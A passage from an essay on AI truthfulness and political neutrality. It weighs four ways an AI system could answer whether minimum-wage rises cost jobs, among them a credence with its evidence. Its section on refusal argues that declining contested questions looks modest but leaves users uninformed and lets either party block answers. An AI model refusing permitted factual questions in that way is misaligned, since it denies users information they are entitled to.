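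Evans and colleagues feared that someone would capture this kind of arrangement, although its existence doesn't prove that anyone has. The rules cover only what the government buys, and the order directs OMB to leave vendors room for different approaches. An acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) describes the aim as maintaining public trust by keeping government AI neutral and nonpartisan. But AP-NORC's polls showed that trust in federal agencies' information changes with the president's party. Democrats may well distrust a truth standard enforced by Trump's agencies, as Republicans would have distrusted the same standard under Biden.

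### Four answers to one question

Evans and colleagues use the minimum wage as an example of a topic on which informed people reasonably disagree. Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. The table gives four ways to answer, with invented figures.

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "No, raising the minimum wage does not cost jobs." |
| Attributed verdict | "In a recent survey of 100 economists, 45 said that it costs few or no jobs, 30 said that it costs many, and 25 were unsure." |
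| Credence with evidence | "I think it is about 65% likely that a moderate rise costs few jobs. Seven of the ten careful studies I found show no clear loss, but most covered small rises." |
| Refusal | "This is a contested political question, so I can't answer it." |

The bare verdict is short and makes it easy to hold the system accountable later, but it answers none of the objections about training, scale and sources. The user can't tell whose verdicts shaped it or which sources the system relied on, and a billion users would take it as a ruling. Evans and colleagues would consider such a confident answer negligent, even if it turned out to be right.

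Attributing the verdict means the system is no longer the judge, which mostly answers the objection about scale. It also eases the objection about training, because graders from both parties can agree on what 45 economists said while disagreeing about whether those economists are right. But the system still had to pick the survey, and it could have picked one of employers or workers instead. Someone who thinks economists are biased learns only what people he distrusts believe. Attribution can also hide the system's own view. If the system has good reason to think the economists are wrong, quoting them without comment leaves a false impression, which Anthropic's rules on selective emphasis forbid.

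The best response to the objection about sources is to give a credence with its evidence, so that the user can see what the system relied on and disagree with it. A reader who thinks small rises prove nothing about large ones can discount the seven studies and reach a lower figure. But he can't inspect how training shaped which studies the system classes as "careful", and many readers will remember only the 65%. A precise figure can also suggest too much certainty. Evans and colleagues point out that someone who weighs all the evidence and declares God exactly 72% likely to exist is making a very confident claim. They recommend stating uncertainty in ways that encourage people to consult other sources, though they admit users would find constant caveats very irritating.

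Refusing to answer looks more modest than it is, because somebody still had to decide during training which questions count as too contested. Refusal does meet the objections about scale and sources, since the system gives no verdict for a billion people to follow and names no source. Like a system that never states anything, it is also honest and truthful by definition. But the user learns nothing, and if the system refuses whenever the parties disagree, either party can prevent an answer on any fact by disputing it. OpenAI addressed this in an earlier Model Spec, where it told its models to "seek the truth together" with users. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the rule that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

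How a system should answer depends on how easily people can check the claim. For the number of libraries that closed, a bare verdict with a link does little harm, since any resident who doubts it can count them. For the minimum wage, a system gives users the most to argue with if it states its confidence and its evidence, then what economists think. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest that systems that contradict a consensus might be required to say what the consensus is. The election-fraud claim is harder to handle. A system can be confident that fraud did not decide the 2020 election and can list the recounts and court rulings, but doubters already reject the officials and judges who issued them. Even if the system reports honestly, many of them would still think it was claiming the authority to settle the question.
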